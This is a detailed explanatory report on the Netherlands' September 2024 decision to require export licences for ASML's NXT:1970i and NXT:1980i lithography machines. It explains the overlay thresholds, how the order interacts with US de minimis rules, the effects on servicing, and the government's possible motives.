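# The Dutch decision of September 2024 to license exports of ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i

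## How the United States came to license two Dutch machines, up to November 2023

On 6 September 2024 the Dutch government extended its export controls to two older chipmaking machines, the TWINSCAN NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, sold by the Dutch company ASML. From the next day ASML needed a Dutch licence to ship either model out of the European Union. Until then it had needed a US licence to sell them to certain factories in China. The Dutch listing ended the US requirement under a clause of the US regulations that ASML cited in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024).

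The US license requirement dated from November 2023, when the United States extended its export controls to a class of machines that the Netherlands had chosen earlier that year not to control. The two models fell into that class because of a single measurement, the accuracy with which a machine lines up one printed pattern with another.

### Immersion lithography and overlay

A lithography machine prints the pattern of a chip onto a silicon wafer one layer at a time, and a finished chip may have about sixty layers. The machine shines light through a mask that carries the pattern of one layer, and a lens projects the image, four times smaller, onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Other machines then etch the image into the wafer or fill it with material, and the wafer returns to the lithography machine for the next layer.

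How fine the detail can be depends on the wavelength of the light and on the numerical aperture of the lens, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens brings to the wafer. Dutch and US export law use the same formula for the finest detail a machine can print:

finest detail = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The machines at issue use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light of 193 nanometres (nm). The aperture of a lens in air cannot exceed 1, so the formula never gives less than about 48 nm. In immersion DUV lithography, a thin layer of water between lens and wafer allows an aperture of 1.35, which lowers the result to about 36 nm. ASML's product page for the *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* gives a slightly coarser 38 nm. Both laws set their threshold at 45 nm, which a 193 nm machine can reach only with water under the lens.

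ASML's EUV machines, which print with extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nm, are at the top of its range, and the Netherlands has never allowed them to go to China. The best immersion DUV machines, the NXT:2000i and its successors, come next. The NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i rank below those, at about the middle of the range, according to a Reuters report carried by XM, *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*. They are old by industry standards, and ASML (2015) announced the first shipment of one version of the NXT:1980i, the NXT:1980Di, in September 2015. A faster version, the *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi*, prints 330 wafers an hour, and ASML markets it for "mid-critical" layers, those just above the most delicate transistor layers, in both advanced and mature chips. The same model can therefore be used to make smartphone processors or chips of much older design, which shaped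 the US rule.

ASML's older *TWINSCAN NXT:1965Ci* has the same aperture and 38 nm resolution as the NXT:1980Di, but the two differ in overlay, the accuracy with which a machine places a new pattern on top of an earlier one. Export law uses a version of this measure called dedicated chuck overlay (DCO), which compares two patterns printed by the same machine. A lower DCO means greater accuracy, and ASML specifies 2.5 nm or less for the NXT:1965Ci and 1.6 nm or less for the NXT:1980Di.

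René Raaijmakers described how ASML measures overlay error in *ASML reduces DUV overlay error to 1 nanometer*. The machine uses a mask with a 7 by 7 grid of measurement marks. It prints the grid in one layer and again in the next, and its alignment sensor measures how far apart the marks in each pair are. Between 2010 and the arrival of the NXT:2000i, ASML reduced the error from 3 nm to 1.4 nm, and the NXT:2050i reached 1 nm. ASML's Bart Paarhuis explained in the article that customers pay for this improvement because misaligned features in neighbouring layers touch over a smaller area, which raises resistance and makes the chip run slower and use more energy.

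Overlay matters still more in multipatterning, where a chipmaker builds one fine layer from several exposures. Suppose a machine can print at most one line every 76 nm. A chipmaker who wants a line every 38 nm can print half of them, then print the other half in the spaces between. If the finished lines are 19 nm wide, the gaps should be 19 nm wide too. An error of 2.5 nm in the second exposure leaves gaps of 16.5 nm on one side of a line and 21.5 nm on the other, while an error of 1.4 nm leaves gaps of 17.6 nm and 20.4 nm. This example is simplified. In some techniques, the first set of lines determines the position of the second, but these usually need further exposures to trim the lines, and those exposures must be accurately aligned too. The errors add up with every exposure. Tom's Hardware, writing about a later Chinese process, warned that in the wiring layers the share of working chips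 can suddenly collapse once the errors exceed the design's tolerance.

Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, which went on sale in China at the end of August 2023, ran on a processor made by the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to see how they were made, reported in *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro* that SMIC had used its second-generation 7 nm process, achieved without EUV. That was more advanced than the 14 nm at which Washington had hoped to hold China. The result was not a great technical surprise, since it had precedents. TechInsights' *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* notes that TSMC and Intel had both made 7 nm products with immersion DUV machines, though production took longer and yields were probably lower.

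SMIC made the chip with equipment from ASML and the US firms Lam Research and Applied Materials, according to a Bloomberg report in Fortune (2024). This does not show that SMIC used the NXT:1980i in particular, because until September 2023 ASML could also sell China the more accurate NXT:2000i without a Dutch licence. The chip is good evidence that immersion DUV with multipatterning can reach 7 nm, but weaker evidence of what a plant could do with only the two older models.

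### The Dutch order of 2023

The Netherlands had already written its own controls by the time the phone appeared. On 8 March 2023 Liesje Schreinemacher, then minister for foreign trade, told parliament that wider control of chipmaking equipment was needed because of new technology and the geopolitical situation. She wrote in her letter, printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), that the government aimed to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, avoid unwanted long-term strategic dependence, and preserve Dutch technological leadership. Officials would assess each application against all three aims, considering the product, its possible uses, the end user and the destination country.

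States usually control new civilian technology with military uses through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on a common list. The EU then copies the additions into Annex I of its dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821. But the group decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so Schreinemacher thought agreement unlikely. She proposed submitting the Dutch ideas there anyway while also setting up a national list.

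Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation allows a member state to require licences for goods not listed in Annex I on grounds of public security or human rights. Article 4 of the Dutch strategic goods decree (*Besluit strategische goederen*) lets the trade minister do this by ministerial order. Schreinemacher signed the order on 23 June 2023. The Staatscourant published it on 30 June as the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), and it took effect on 1 September.

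The order bars anyone from exporting the listed equipment from the Netherlands without the minister's licence. "Export" means taking goods out of the EU's customs territory, so a shipment from Veldhoven to Germany needs no licence. The requirement is the same whether the customer is in China, Taiwan or the United States. Besides lithography equipment, the list covers certain deposition machines and EUV accessories, along with related software, technology and specially designed parts. Sources told BNN Bloomberg (2023) that ASML would therefore also need approval to maintain and repair controlled machines.

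Exporters apply to Dutch customs on forms from its import and export office, the Centrale Dienst voor In- en Uitvoer (CDIU). They must name the destination, the recipient and the end user, and customs can ask for the sales contract and a declaration of end use. The minister can attach conditions to a licence or withdraw it later, for example if foreign or security policy requires it. Within months, the government partly revoked a licence for NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i machines, which affected a few customers in China, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024).

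The ministry expected only 24 applications at the start and about 20 a year after that, from very few companies.

Among lithography machines that use light of 193 nm or longer, the order covers only those that can print detail of 45 nm or finer and have a maximum DCO of 1.50 nm or less. The NXT:2000i, at 1.4 nm, is within the DCO limit. The NXT:1980Di is outside it because its specified maximum is 1.6 nm, although ASML demonstrated 1.2 nm on that machine in 2015. ASML read the order the same way, writing in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) that the controls concerned only the NXT:2000i and later immersion systems.

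ASML had an interest in this line because customers at the mature end of the market could keep buying its less advanced immersion machines. When the plans came out in March, ASML said in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) that these machines served those customers well.

### The US rule of October 2023

The United States wanted controls to cover less advanced machines than the Dutch order did, and had said so privately before the order was published. The South China Morning Post's *US and Netherlands set to hit China's chip makers with one-two punch* reported in June 2023 that a planned US rule would require licences for shipments to about half a dozen Chinese facilities, including one run by SMIC. The Huawei phone came out two months later, so it cannot have been the origin of the plan, though it may have hardened opinion in Washington.

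The agency responsible was the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its difficulty was jurisdiction, because ASML assembles its immersion machines in the Netherlands. The EAR apply to a foreign product if it contains enough controlled US content. Under this de minimis rule, the threshold for China is normally 25% of the product's value. ASML's machines do have American parts; for the NXT:2050i, for instance, Raaijmakers lists a stage from ASML's factory in Wilton, Connecticut, and laser components from its Californian subsidiary Cymer. But the total had stayed below 25%, which kept the machines outside the EAR.

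BIS changed this with *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), published on 17 October and effective from 17 November. The rule divides immersion machines that can print detail of 45 nm or finer into two classes on the US control list. One covers machines with a maximum DCO of 1.50 nm or less, the same limit as in the Dutch order. The other, which is new, covers those above 1.50 nm and up to 2.4 nm, which just excludes the NXT:1965Ci at 2.5 nm. Machines in either class need a licence if they are subject to the EAR and bound for Macau or a group of countries under US arms embargoes, including China.

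BIS then removed the threshold for the new class alone. Under section 734.4(a)(3) of the EAR, these machines have no de minimis level, so any controlled US content is enough to bring one under US law. Under this zero-percent rule, the less accurate machines faced a stricter test of US content than the better ones, because the Netherlands already controlled the better ones.

The zero-percent rule, Section 734.4(a)(3) of the EAR, covers a machine only if it is destined for the development or production of advanced-node logic chips. These are chips of the 16/14 nm generation or finer, or with non-planar transistors (which rise above the surface of the wafer instead of lying flat in it). The EAR also count flash memory with 128 layers or more and working memory at 18 nm or less as advanced, but this section does not refer to them. The rule therefore did not cover an NXT:1980i bound for a Chinese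 memory plant, however modern, or for a plant making 28 nm logic.

Where a licence is required, BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial. It presumes approval instead if the plant in China belongs to a company headquartered in the United States or a listed partner country, or if a comparable foreign product outside the EAR is available. In practice, the burden fell on Chinese-owned makers of advanced logic chips.

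The events of September 2024 depended on an exception to the zero-percent rule. The rule does not apply if the country from which the machine was first exported "has a commodity specified on an export control list." In its commentary, BIS described this as a country that maintains an equivalent control for equipment meeting the parameters of the new class. The Dutch order of 2023 listed some immersion machines, which might seem to satisfy the exception's loose wording, but it did not meet BIS's description because the list stopped at 1.50 nm. In a footnote, BIS named Japan as the one country it regarded as having acted. Japan had put immersion lithography equipment on its control list for all destinations in July 2023.

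The exception requires a country to list the machines, but neither the text nor the commentary makes it depend on how that country decides the applications it receives. The Netherlands could therefore take over the licensing of the NXT:1980i whenever it chose, by changing one number in its own order. Until it did, a machine leaving Veldhoven for an advanced logic plant in China needed a US licence but not a Dutch one.

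| Machine | Maximum DCO | Dutch licence for export outside the EU | US content needed for US jurisdiction, sale to an advanced logic plant in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:2050i | 1.0 nm | Yes | More than 25% |
| NXT:2000i | 1.4 nm | Yes | More than 25% |
| NXT:1980Di | 1.6 nm | No | Any |
| NXT:1965Ci | 2.5 nm | No | More than 25% |

*Position on 17 November 2023.*

Discussion at the time was almost entirely about the NXT:1980Di, but ASML's September 2024 statement makes clear that the NXT:1970i belonged to the same class.

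Some press accounts misidentified the rule that had changed. Paul van Gerven (2023), in *New US export restrictions sideline Dutch government*, correctly reported that the minimum US content had gone from 25% to zero, but described the change as a use of the foreign direct product rule. An earlier Bits&Chips article, *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well*, did the same. The foreign direct product rule is a separate provision, Section 734.9 of the EAR, which applies to foreign goods made with US technology or equipment and can apply even if they contain no American parts. The United States had used it to stop TSMC and other manufacturers from supplying Huawei with advanced chips. The de minimis rule depends only on a product's US content. The difference matters to the Netherlands because the exception for countries with their own listing is part of the zero-percent rule and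 gives no protection against a claim under the foreign direct product rule.

### What ASML expected the rule to do

On the day BIS released the text, ASML said in its *Statement regarding US government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) that it understood the rule to apply to a limited number of advanced plants in China and would ask the US authorities to clarify the scope.

Peter Wennink, then chief executive, was more definite in a call with investors that week. According to Export Compliance Daily's *ASML Says New US Chip Controls Will Affect More of Its Equipment Sales*, he said that the NXT:1980 was now off limits for "a handful of fabs" (chip factories) and that the vast majority of ASML's Chinese customers needed no licence. "We can just ship," he said. He conceded that the company had made sales to those few fabs in 2023 that it would not make in 2024. Roger Dassen,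 the finance chief, expected lower sales of immersion machines to China to reduce profit margins slightly.

The published rule names no factories, so the "handful" comes from what ASML had been told and from unnamed sources, which agree with each other. A Bloomberg report carried by Air Freight News in October put the number at six plants, including one of SMIC's, close to the half-dozen in the June reports. According to the same report, Wennink told investors that the US and Dutch controls together would affect up to 15% of ASML's sales in China. That figure includes the NXT:2000i and later machines, and ASML gave no separate figure for the NXT:1980i. After further talks with US officials, the company repeated on 1 January 2024 that the rule restricted certain mid-critical immersion machines for a limited number of advanced production facilities.

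## What the order of 6 September 2024 changed

Reinette Klever, then the Dutch minister for foreign trade and development, signed the order on 2 September 2024. The Staatscourant, the government gazette, published it on 6 September as *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), and it took effect the next day. The 2023 order had come with two months' notice. This time the ministry, which had involved the industry beforehand, gave one day's notice and said this would spare companies significant disadvantage.

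The order has three short articles. They update the minister's title in the 2023 order, replace its annex, and set the starting date while preserving licences already granted. The annex lists the controlled goods, and its replacement is what changed for ASML. The order left in place the prohibition on exporting listed goods without a licence and the minister's power to withdraw a licence.

### The new entry

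The new entry, 3B801.f.6, covers steppers and scanners (machines that expose a wafer one field at a time) that use light with a wavelength of 193 nm or longer, can print details of 45 nm or smaller, and have a maximum DCO above 1.50 nm but no higher than 2.40 nm. Machines with a DCO of 1.50 nm or less already needed a licence under the neighbouring entry, 3B801.f.5, which has the same limits for wavelength and detail.

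The order's separate entry follows the two classes that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had created in 2023 and uses the same figures. This match helped to secure the US exception, for which BIS expected an equivalent control. Klever could have covered the same machines by raising the old limit from 1.50 to 2.40 nm. A Dutch ceiling of 2.0 nm would still have covered the NXT:1980i but left part of the US class unlisted.

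Under the rules on the customs application form, Douane's *Aanvraag Vergunning uitvoer geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders*, an individual licence covers only one entry and one destination. An individual licence for an NXT:2000i does not cover an NXT:1980i, which falls under a separate entry.

Two matching entries cover software specially designed for developing, producing or using the machines (3D806) and the technology required for the same purposes (3E806). In export law, technology means technical information, such as drawings and repair instructions. The annex heading extends the controls to specially designed parts and accessories, so a wafer stage made for an NXT:1980i needs a licence even when ASML ships it separately.

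The ministry moved the Dutch entries to an 800 series of codes because some of the old codes had come to stand for different products on the EU's list. The 2023 order, published in the Staatscourant, had used the EU's own series and listed immersion machines under 3B001.f.4. The conflict arose when the EU amended Annex I of its dual-use regulation on 15 September 2023, two weeks after that order took effect. Existing licences kept their old codes and remained valid until they expired, while pending applications received the new ones.

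The Government of the Netherlands described the other amendments as technical and textual clarifications in *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), but at least one extended the controls to more machines. An entry for machines that deposit thin metal films had applied only if a source vessel was designed for temperatures above 45 °C. The new annex lowers that threshold to 30 °C.

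### Working out which machines it covers

The test for finest detail separates immersion machines from dry ones, which print through air. ASML gives the NXT:1980Di a numerical aperture of 1.35:

0.25 × 193 nm ÷ 1.35 = 35.7 nm

This is below the 45 nm limit. The lens of the dry machine in ASML's *TWINSCAN XT:1460K* reaches an aperture of 0.93 at most:

0.25 × 193 nm ÷ 0.93 = 51.9 nm

The dry machine is therefore outside both Dutch entries, regardless of its overlay. The faster dry model described in ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1470* has the same maximum aperture, so it is also outside both.

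The EU list also has a 45 nm limit, but it does not cover immersion machines because the EU formula multiplies by 0.35 instead of 0.25. Under the entry as corrected in the Official Journal of the European Union (2022), an aperture of 1.35 gives 50.0 nm. A 193 nm machine would need an aperture of about 1.50 to reach 45 nm, which is more than a film of water allows. The Dutch constant is closer to what the machines can do, since ASML's stated resolution of 38 nm corresponds to a constant of about 0.27.

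Overlay then determines which immersion machines the order covers. The NXT:1980Di, whose overlay was 0.1 nm above the 2023 limit, falls within the new band, while the NXT:1965Ci is just outside it.

| Machine | Aperture | Finest detail by the Dutch formula | Specified maximum DCO | 2023 list | List from 7 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:2000i | 1.35 | 35.7 nm | 1.4 nm | Listed | Listed (f.5) |
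| NXT:1980Di | 1.35 | 35.7 nm | 1.6 nm | Not listed | Listed (f.6) |
| NXT:1965Ci | 1.35 | 35.7 nm | 2.5 nm | Not listed | Not listed |
| XT:1460K (dry) | 0.93 | 51.9 nm | 3.5 nm | Not listed | Not listed |

The new entry also makes it less important whether a machine is classified by its specified or measured performance. An NXT:1980Di classified by the 1.2 nm that ASML had demonstrated, rather than by its specification, would have needed a Dutch licence from the start. Every value up to 2.40 nm now falls under one entry or the other, so the choice affects only the code on the licence. The same question could in principle arise for an NXT:1965Ci that performed slightly better than its specification, but ASML did not name that model among those newly needing a Dutch licence.

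### How licensing moved to The Hague

No US official had to approve the transfer. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.4 De minimis U.S. content*, the exception to the zero-percent rule applies once the country of first export has put the machine on its export control list. From 7 September the ordinary 25% threshold applied again. ASML's immersion machines fall below it, so the US licence requirement lapsed. ASML read the rule the same way and said it would now apply to the Dutch government for export licences for both models.

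The January 2025 version of the footnote in which BIS recorded Japan's listing still did not mention the Netherlands. This omission probably has no legal effect, because BIS had introduced the footnote as information about countries with equivalent controls, and the exception itself depends on the listing. The wording is less clear about a used machine that left the Netherlands before the class was added to the Dutch list in September 2024.

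The United States kept several other powers over the same trade. A machine with more than 25% US content would still need a US licence. Section 744.6 of the EAR also bars "US persons", a term that includes American citizens and companies, from shipping or servicing equipment for advanced chip plants in China without a licence, even if the equipment is outside the EAR. In October 2023 BIS exempted individuals working for companies based in the United States or closely allied countries, saying that allied governments had their own controls or might establish them. This exemption covers ASML's American employees, but BIS can amend it. The exception that ASML relied on also offered no protection against a new foreign direct product rule.

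### A wider requirement, but not a ban

For most exports of the two models, the order created a licence requirement where neither the Dutch nor the US government had one before. Only a few sales moved from US to Dutch licensing.

| Destination of an NXT:1980i shipped from Veldhoven | Licence needed on 6 September 2024 | Licence needed on 7 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic plant in China | US | Dutch |
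| Memory plant in China | None | Dutch |
| 28 nm logic plant in China | None | Dutch |
| Any plant in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States | None | Dutch |
| Any plant in Germany | None | None |

The Dutch requirement applies to every use and every destination outside the EU, whereas the US rule depended on what the buyer would make. Dutch officials consider the buyer's plans only when they decide on a license application. When a member of parliament asked whether the government wanted to restrict ASML's exports to China, Klever answered on 4 October that it did not (Tweede Kamer, 2024). She described the measure as country-neutral and said it checks exports without limiting them.

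BIS reviewed applications for Chinese-owned advanced logic plants with a presumption of denial, whereas the Dutch order contains no presumption either way. On paper, this made a licence for those plants slightly more plausible than before, but the result depends on how the ministry weighs each case, which the order does not specify.

US controls could also apply after a machine is delivered, because the EAR cover re-exports and transfers within a country. A resale from one Chinese plant to another could therefore need US approval. The Dutch order applies when goods leave the Netherlands, and later control depends on licence conditions and the parties' declarations. According to the Douane form, the exporter normally supplies a statement of end use legalised by the authorities or an authorised body, often a chamber of commerce. The exporter also undertakes not to ship if it has reason to believe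 the goods will not reach the named recipient or end user.

The order also leaves a gap inside Europe, because it covers only exports from the Netherlands. It would not apply if a German chipmaker sold a used NXT:1980i to China and shipped it from Germany. Other member states can adopt the Dutch requirement under the EU regulation, but Schreinemacher told the Tweede Kamer in March 2023 that it was uncertain whether they would do so straight away, since only a limited number of countries have such equipment.

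### Nine applications, then five a year

The ministry expected companies to submit nine extra licence applications initially and five a year after that. It estimated their costs at €15,000 to €24,000 initially and €15,000 to €25,000 a year. The annual estimate is €3,000 to €5,000 per application, so it can only cover administrative work, not delayed or lost sales.

Five applications a year seems very few for a company of ASML's size. *Financial performance*, in ASML's 2024 annual report, records sales of 418 lithography systems, including 374 DUV machines. China accounted for about €8.9 billion of system sales, or 41%, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. The DUV total includes dry machines and older types, and ASML gives no separate figure for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. Even so, Chinese chipmakers alone probably bought more than five of these two models a year, because they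 were the best immersion machines they could buy without a Dutch licence.

The most likely explanation is that one application can cover many machines. The customs form has a field for quantity, and applicants can use it to request either an individual licence or a global licence, which can cover several entries on the list and several destinations. The 2023 estimate of about 20 applications a year supports this explanation, because it had to cover all the more accurate immersion machines and the other listed equipment, including sales to chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. The ministry must already have assumed that a single licence would cover repeated deliveries. It may also have guessed too low, but either way the number of applications is a poor guide to how much trade the order affects.

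The form also allows a *sondage*, a trial application that a company can submit before it has a signed contract. This lets ASML find out how the government views a customer before committing to a sale.

### Spare parts and servicing

The order also affected machines already in use. A chipmaker with an NXT:1980i needs replacement parts, software updates and repair instructions for years. From 7 September 2024, ASML needed a Dutch licence to send specially designed parts or software for the machine, or the technology required to use it, out of the EU. The transitional clause did not exempt these exports, because it covered only existing licences and this class of machine had never needed one.

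On 11 September, Laurens Dassen, a member of parliament for the Volt party, cited a Bloomberg article and asked whether the government was considering not renewing licences for spare parts for machines that ASML had already sold to Chinese companies. Klever replied on 4 October, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt) aan de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel* (2024). She confirmed that the licence requirement extended to servicing, which she described as the export of specially designed parts, software and technology. The requirement had applied to servicing the newer machines since September 2023 and now applied to servicing the older ones.

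Klever neither confirmed nor denied the plan Dassen had asked about. She wrote that a licence requirement did not mean the government would stop granting licences. Officials would assess the risk of undesirable end use case by case, based on the nature of the goods, the stated use and the end user. Security interests would be decisive, although the government would also consider business interests such as a level playing field. Klever had not examined the precise consequences of granting or refusing particular licences, and said those consequences played no part in the decisions.

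Her description limits the control to things that cross the border. An engineer in China who fits a part already in stock there exports no goods, but repair instructions sent from Veldhoven can count as technology. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) later added the Strategic Services Act as a second legal basis for the order.

Dutch and US controls still overlap for some parts. American-made parts remain subject to the EAR wherever they are, and US end-use rules require a licence to supply them to a Chinese plant that produces advanced-node chips. If ASML ships a specially designed laser component from California through Veldhoven to such a plant, it may need a licence from both governments.

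ASML earned €6.5 billion from servicing and upgrades in 2024, or 23% of its total sales. That figure covers all its machines in all countries, and ASML does not say how much came from the two older models in China.

### ASML's "technical change"

ASML called the new requirement "a technical change" and expected no effect on its financial outlook for 2024 or on the longer-term scenarios it had presented in November 2022. This forecast is credible for the few advanced Chinese plants, because ASML had stopped counting on those sales when the US rule came in. For other customers outside the EU, it depended on the Dutch government licensing routine deliveries and spare parts without much delay.

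ASML's results for 2024 are consistent with that assumption. Total sales rose 2.6% to €28.3 billion, in line with its guidance, and shipments of immersion machines increased. But the order was in force for less than four months of the year, so these figures are only a weak test of the forecast. China's share of sales fell sharply at the end of 2024, according to heise online, but a quarterly fall could as easily reflect the timing of deliveries as difficulty obtaining licences.

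## Why the Netherlands acted, and the US measures then in preparation

Klever gave security as the only reason for the order. Journalists and members of parliament also suggested that The Hague wanted to regain control of a decision Washington had taken over, and that Washington had pressed it to act. All three reasons could apply at once, but the kind of evidence for each differs, because the ministry put only the security argument in writing and Klever refused to discuss her talks with the United States.

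### The security argument

Klever said in her announcement that technological advances had made exports of this equipment riskier, "especially in the current geopolitical context". The Dutch government said that the machines, together with technologies from other countries, can produce advanced chips, which can play a key role in advanced military applications. In the explanatory note in the Staatscourant, the ministry applied this reasoning to machines with a DCO between 1.50 and 2.40 nm and concluded that their uncontrolled export affects public security. EU law required a ground of this kind for a national listing, so the ministry had to give one even if it also had other reasons for the order.

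In October Klever told the Tweede Kamer that the change came from *voortschrijdend inzicht* (understanding that improves with time). She did not say what officials had learned or when. The best-known development that might explain the change is SMIC's 7 nm processor, but it was a year old by then and had precedents elsewhere.

Remarks by ASML's own chief executive that week lent some support to the case for controls. Christophe Fouquet, Wennink's successor, told a Citi conference in New York on 4 September that Chinese chipmakers would be able to reach 7 nm, 5 nm and eventually 3 nm with DUV machines, according to the Reuters report carried by XM. He added that their yields would get steadily worse, so the chips would show engineering skill but make no economic sense. Poor yields matter less for weapons than for phones, because armed forces need fewer chips and a government can absorb the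 cost. They matter more for AI data centres, which need advanced chips in very large numbers.

At the same event, Fouquet said the national security case was "getting harder and harder" to make and that the restrictions had become more "economically motivated", as The Next Web reported in *ASML CEO* (2024). He was talking about the American campaign for further curbs, not the Dutch order, which Klever had signed two days earlier but had not yet published. Fouquet also runs the company with the most to lose from tighter controls.

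Laurens Dassen, the Volt MP who had asked about spare parts, asked how security could be the reason for holding back Dutch lithography machines when US companies had been free to sell very advanced etching equipment to China until October 2022. He said Chinese firms needed that American equipment to make advanced chips on older ASML machines. Klever replied that the Netherlands shared its partners' concerns and that every country makes its own assessment. Dassen's point is a fair criticism of earlier US policy, but it also implies that the NXT:1980i is useful for making advanced chips when a factory has the other tools.

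Reuters named Chinese support for Russia in the war in Ukraine as another important security concern (*ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China, Dutch government says*, 2024). That may be part of what Klever meant by the geopolitical context, although she later told parliament that the government relies mainly on sanctions to keep strategic goods from Russia.

The security argument explains fairly well why the order was so broad, since the US rule had left out even the most advanced memory plants. It explains much less well the upper limit of 2.40 nm, for which the ministry gave no technical reason.

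### Recovering control from Washington

Sovereignty had come up in the Dutch parliament within days of the US rule of October 2023. Het Financieele Dagblad, the Dutch financial daily, reported that the Netherlands had lost control over ASML's exports to China. On 24 October, the Christian Democrat Mustafa Amhaouch used that claim as the title of his question in the Tweede Kamer's weekly question time. He called the unilateral change of rules "hard to swallow, even from a close ally", according to the Curaçao Chronicle's *Dutch politicians angered by U.S. move to block ASML exports to China*. Members of D66 and Volt also wanted the cabinet to stand up for ASML more firmly.

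Schreinemacher, who was still trade minister, did not share their indignation. She said the United States was entitled to make its own security assessment, and she played down the effect of a rule that covered few machines and few countries. She pointed out that ASML has factories in the United States and uses American parts in its machines, and she rejected the suggestion that American economic interests were involved. Reuters' *Dutch lawmakers question new US export restrictions on ASML chip machine* (2023) quotes her as saying that the cabinet did not oppose the rule but that "this should be tackled in a much more European way". She had discussed it with the European commissioners Valdis Dombrovskis and Thierry Breton. Eleven months later, the Netherlands nonetheless responded with a national order.

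ASML had a practical reason to want a single licensing authority. Reuters reported that the company struggled to keep up with separate Dutch and US requirements. In its statement on the new order, ASML said the change would "harmonize the approach for issuing export licenses". Van Gerven (2024) wrote in *China condemns Dutch move to copy US export rules* that the company could again send all its forms to one Dutch address.

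Others have inferred that the government meant to take back control. Reuters described the order as "effectively retaking oversight" from the United States. TrendForce, a market research firm, relayed a Bloomberg report that The Hague was trying to take the initiative instead of following Washington. Klever said neither. Her announcement and the explanatory note do not mention the US licence requirement or the clause that ended it, though ASML cited the clause publicly. The closest she came was to repeat in parliament that the Netherlands decides on its own export controls, which leaves open whether the purpose was to recover the licensing.

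The text of the order is better evidence than the commentary. Its new entry has the same limits as the class for which BIS had offered not to apply its own requirement, and a purely Dutch assessment would have been unlikely to arrive at both figures. The single day's notice, which the ministry had presented as a help to companies, supports the same conclusion. Such short notice of a new restriction would normally hurt an exporter, but each extra day would have kept ASML's sales to advanced logic plants under the US requirement for another day.

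But the Netherlands could have made the same change ten months earlier, in November 2023, so a wish to recover control cannot by itself explain the timing.

### The threat of a foreign direct product rule

In those months the United States was preparing a much wider measure than the zero-percent rule. When Bloomberg published *ASML's China Sales Surge Highlights Risk of Tighter US Curbs* (2024) on 17 July, Washington was considering whether to use the foreign direct product rule against companies including ASML. That would have given it jurisdiction over ASML's sales to China regardless of the value of the American parts in each machine. China had accounted for 49% of ASML's revenue from lithography machines in the second quarter. According to Quartz, US officials were telling the Japanese and Dutch governments that Washington might use the rule if they did not tighten their own controls.

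Two weeks later the danger seemed to have receded. Reuters obtained details of a draft US rule, which RTÉ published in *New US rule on foreign chip equipment exports to China to exempt*. The rule would bar exports from many countries, including Israel, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia, to about half a dozen of China's most advanced chip factories, but would exempt Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and more than thirty other countries. A US official told Reuters that effective controls "rely on multilateral buy-in". ASML's shares rose 6.5% that morning. Bloomberg, in *ASML, Tokyo Electron Dodge New US Chip Export Rules, For Now* (2024), also expected an exemption for Dutch companies but warned that the plans might change.

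Washington continued to use the threat as a bargaining tool. On 29 August Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government would probably not renew some licences for servicing and spare parts in China when they expired at the end of the year. Its sources expected the decision to cover ASML's best DUV machines, some of which could stop working without maintenance. A senior Biden administration official told Bloomberg that Washington had raised the possibility of unilateral measures, including the foreign direct product rule, if allies did not bring their China controls into line. Mark Rutte's government had resisted limits on servicing. The new prime minister, Dick Schoof, a former intelligence chief, spoke of "good negotiations" with the United States and Japan, but said the next day that he would take ASML's economic interests into account.

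Van Gerven's *ASML faces more restrictions in China as Dutch government gives in* (2024) presented the servicing plan as a surrender to American pressure. The reported plan concerned licences for ASML's best DUV machines, which the Netherlands already controlled, whereas the order that followed eight days later added two older models to the list. On 10 September the foreign ministry indicated to Reuters that it was not planning additional servicing restrictions, but the government could still let a licence lapse without a new rule. By late November, however, The Hague and Tokyo were showing little interest in moving closer to Washington before Donald Trump returned to office, according to Hawkins's *U.S. preps China chip curbs that stop short of early proposals* (2024). Hawkins described the summer's threat as a hardball tactic that both governments had regarded as a draconian overreach.

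The US applied heavy pressure in the weeks before the order, but the record contains no direct evidence that this pressure produced it. The order would also have been a strange concession, since it ended a US presumption of denial, although Washington did gain from its wider scope. Reuters judged it a practical move that should ease some of the tension between the two governments.

The US rule of 2023 put more certain pressure on the Netherlands, which could regain the licensing decision only by adopting the American definition of what needed control. This reading fits the text of the order best. On this reading, the Dutch interest in control and the American interest in alignment both led to the order, and the talks of summer 2024 may explain its timing.

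### What the United States published in September and December

The US Commerce Department issued new export rules on 5 September, a day before the Dutch announcement. Reuters noted that the Dutch order adopted American wording in its passages on lithography. Klever had already signed the order on 2 September, before the US rules came out, and the limits of 1.50 and 2.40 nm had been public since October 2023. Officials may well have coordinated the two publications, but shared wording alone cannot prove it. The US rules issued in September were separate from the foreign direct product rule, which was still in draft.

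BIS put that rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), into effect on 2 December, published it three days later and gave exporters until the end of the month to comply with most of it. BIS wrote that China was responding to earlier controls by building more factories and funding its own toolmakers. It now claimed jurisdiction over some foreign equipment because the equipment contained components, such as chips, that nobody could produce without US technology, a test that almost any modern machine could meet.

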